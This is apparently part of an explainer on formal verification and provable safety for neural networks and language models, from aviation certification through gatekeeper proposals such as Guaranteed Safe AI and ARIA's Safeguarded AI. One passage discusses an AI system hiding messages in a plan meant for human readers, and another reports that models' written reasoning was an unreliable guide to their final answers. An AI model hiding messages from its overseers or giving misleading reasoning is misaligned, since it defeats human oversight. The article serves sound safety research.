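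EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in operation than in development. One formula in the guidance limits this gap, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the capacity of the type of network. With a million examples, $d=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.23, so a network with 1 percent errors in training could have up to 24 percent in operation. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and allows developers to use a large, separate test set instead.

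The guidance calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That is fair for image networks, but verifiers had already proved global properties of the small ACAS Xu networks. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with the aerospace company Collins, was more positive, concluding that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour.

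EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. The consultation closed on 12 August. In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and how far people rely on the system.

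As of November 2026, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were also developing a joint process standard for aircraft. According to *GURU*, the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

Regulators are cautious about networks that keep learning in use. EASA's 2024 guidance does not accept them, and Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within defined conditions. Even for fixed networks, developers must choose much of the evidence themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining a network's operating conditions, but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them.

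## How much of this applies to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The network is a fixed function, so the earlier methods apply in principle. In practice, what they can guarantee depends mostly on whether a formula can express the requirement.

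| Requirement | Can a formula express it? | Available guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The answer follows a grammar | yes, exactly | every finished answer, whatever the weights |
| Synonyms don't change the answer | yes, given a list of synonyms | proofs for individual texts and small networks |
| The answer does no harm | no, only a substitute such as a toxicity score | limits on the probability of a bad answer to one prompt |

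### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

Constrained decoding forces an answer to follow a grammar, such as the rules for a valid data record. Before drawing each token, the decoder finds which tokens can still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This is a constraint layer for text. Every finished answer follows the grammar, even if the model's weights are random, but an answer that reaches the length limit may be incomplete.

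The grammar does not constrain the meaning of the output. If a hospital requires a drug name followed by a dose in milligrams, 5 mg and 500 mg both fit the format. The developer can add a maximum dose to the grammar, but the right dose depends on the patient.

Constrained decoding can make the content worse. Suppose the network gives the opening A a probability of 0.9 and the opening B a probability of 0.1. The only valid ending has a probability of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The valid answer that starts with B therefore has a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.009 for the one that starts with A. But the decoder allows both openings because each can lead to a valid answer, so it picks A nine times in ten and then forces the improbable ending.

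### Stability when words change

A program that classifies film reviews should give the same result if someone replaces "film" with "movie". If a review has 100 words and each has eight synonyms, there are $9^{100}$ versions of the review, or about $10^{95}$. A verifier can cover them all at once because the network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each word, the verifier constructs a box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. It then passes all the boxes through the network using interval bound propagation (IBP).

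The cost of most such proofs grows with the length of the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, looked for proofs that hold however much text comes before the review. They studied networks that read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, including Mamba, a well-known design of this kind. Each number in the memory changes by a rule of the form

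$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1}+u_t$$

where $a_t$ controls how quickly the network forgets and $u_t$ is what the new token adds. Suppose $a_t$ is always 0.9 and each token adds between 0.9 and 1.1. Starting from zero, the memory approaches the range from 9 to 11. After any number of tokens, including none, it lies between 0 and 11. A verifier can compute both ranges without reading an endless text, but the one that covers every length is much wider.

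In the networks Xie and Alanwar tested, $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the text. They extended the calculation to a passage repeated any number of times, with different synonyms allowed in each copy. They trained networks with two layers of width 64 on film reviews of up to 512 words. With ordinary training, IBP overestimated the networks' sensitivity by a factor of about 500 to 178,000 and could not prove any guarantees for synonym substitutions. Certified training reduced this factor to about 2.

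A simplified recurrent network called minGRU gave the best results and classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly. The table shows how the share of reviews with a proof changed as the preceding text grew.

| Text before the review | Reviews with a proof |
|---|---|
| none | 75.0% |
| one copy of a neutral passage | 73.8% |
| 1,024 tokens | 73.8% |
| any number of copies | 72.2% |

An earlier attempt had failed because training on short texts can hide a problem that appears in long ones. In Mamba and minGRU, a part of the memory that forgets slowly also takes in little from each token. If $a_t$ is 0.9999, that part reaches only about 5 percent of its final level after 512 tokens, so the training loss barely reflects the uncertainty that builds up later. Xie and Alanwar solved this for minGRU by including the bound for any number of copies in the training loss. Mamba kept 99 percent of its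 proofs with the same method and a limit on memory, but its accuracy fell below 78 percent in two of three runs.

The minGRU networks in the table also had a memory limit of about 512 tokens. They retain no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 further words, so some of their stability comes from forgetting, although the minGRU proofs also held without the limit.

A more serious restriction is on what the preceding text may contain. For the minGRU networks, proofs covered 75.7 percent of reviews when that text was a single neutral word repeated any number of times, but none when each position could hold any of eight words. An attacker who can write freely has far more than eight words to choose from at each position.

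### The gap in size

Most deployed language models are transformers, which are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the text. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $q$ and also at most $k$. The smaller of the two is the tighter limit, but using it everywhere would create exponentially many cases. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead use the weighted average

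$$qk \le (1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,k$$

and search for the value of $\alpha$ that gives the best proof. This limit is valid for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so a poor search can lose a proof but cannot produce a false one. In transformers with six layers, the method proved stability for changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could handle.

Those transformers classify a text as positive or negative, and each proof covers a change to only one word. The six layers contain about nine million weights, calculated from the dimensions that Liu and colleagues give. An open model with 70 billion parameters is more than 7,000 times as large and generates whole answers instead of choosing between two labels. Verifiers still struggle with some transformers of fewer than 80,000 parameters, as the 2026 verification competition showed.

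*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. So far this is a forecast based on progress with smaller networks.

### The probability of a bad answer

A verifier can handle a much larger model if it considers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) runs the model repeatedly on that prompt and builds a tree of its possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program classifies each finished answer as acceptable or not. If acceptable answers account for 60 percent of the probability so far and bad ones for 15 percent, the remaining 25 percent belongs to answers the tool has not yet examined, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 60 and 85 percent.

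The evaluation covered five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The toxicity test used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, and a prompt counted as risky if the chance of a toxic answer exceeded 10 percent. For Llama 3.3, the largest model, the tool proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, leaving 20 undecided. Drawing random answers with the same budget proved only 34 risky and none safe. Qwen3-4B did better, with 54 prompts proved risky and 142 proved safe.

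"Safe" is a weak label here, since it allows a toxic answer up to one time in ten. An answer counts as toxic if a particular classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5, and that classifier can be wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold relative to the program that judges the answers. The toxicity test limited answers to 32 tokens because the tree grows too quickly for longer ones.

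Results from the tool also give a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. Two models reasoned about a programming task before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, the final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for the other.

### Training with a limit on harm

Developers mostly make chatbots safer by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses two such networks. One estimates how helpful an answer is, $R$, and the other how harmful it is, $C$. Training then aims to

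$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. Training enforces the limit with an adjustable weight, as in the constrained learning of Chamon and Ribeiro.

The limit applies to the average harm score across prompts. Suppose the answers to 990 prompts each score −1 and the answers to ten others each score 50. The average is −0.49, so the model stays within the limit although ten answers are very harmful. An attacker who finds those ten prompts can use them repeatedly.

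Later variants penalise each prompt that exceeds the limit, or cap the average over the worst few percent of cases. These are better targets, but training still checks them only on sampled prompts and answers. The harm score is also a learned estimate. If the second network scores a dangerous instruction as harmless, the language model can satisfy the constraint and still give the instruction. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, most defences for language models, including RLHF, still lack provable guarantees.

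### Proving the plan instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid analysing the weights. The approach needs three components: a world model that describes how actions affect the surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier can examine the AI system itself or only its output, such as a plan. If it examines only the output, a gatekeeper lets a plan through only if it comes with a valid proof.

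Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. In the world model, tomorrow's demand is at most 1,100 megawatts and any one station may fail. The specification requires supply to meet demand. A plan with four 400-megawatt stations passes because any three can supply 1,200 megawatts, but a plan with three fails because two can supply only 800. The gatekeeper checks only this arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on how large the AI system is or how well it learned.

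The proof depends on the world model being accurate. If a heatwave raises demand to 1,300 megawatts, the approved plan can cause a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe remains safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

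### Can the world model be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He thinks it would be better to study the threats directly. He also doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

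Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal methods to check its landing software for internal faults, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

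Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be cautious instead of exact. To rule out an infection, it may be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests an even simpler rule, that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences on an approved list. He agrees that bounding the weights of transformers is unlikely to be practical and says this is why gatekeepers should be used.

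These replies work for machines with a narrow task, but less well when the danger lies in how people react to what they read. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Dickson raises a similar problem with misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repost it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She sees better prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and software.

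A plan can also carry a hidden message to the people who read it. Ammann proposes accepting a plan only if it is provably the only correct one. The AI system can then give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This is a strong defence, but many practical problems have more than one good solution.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Ammann now directs it. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* has three co-authors funded by the programme, so some of the money also supports differentiable logic.

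The programme has changed course because AI has advanced faster than its founders expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce checkable proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first area of application.

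The original plan also sought agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, for example by having AI write software that comes with a proof. One precedent is seL4, a verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In mid-2026, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to try to break them.
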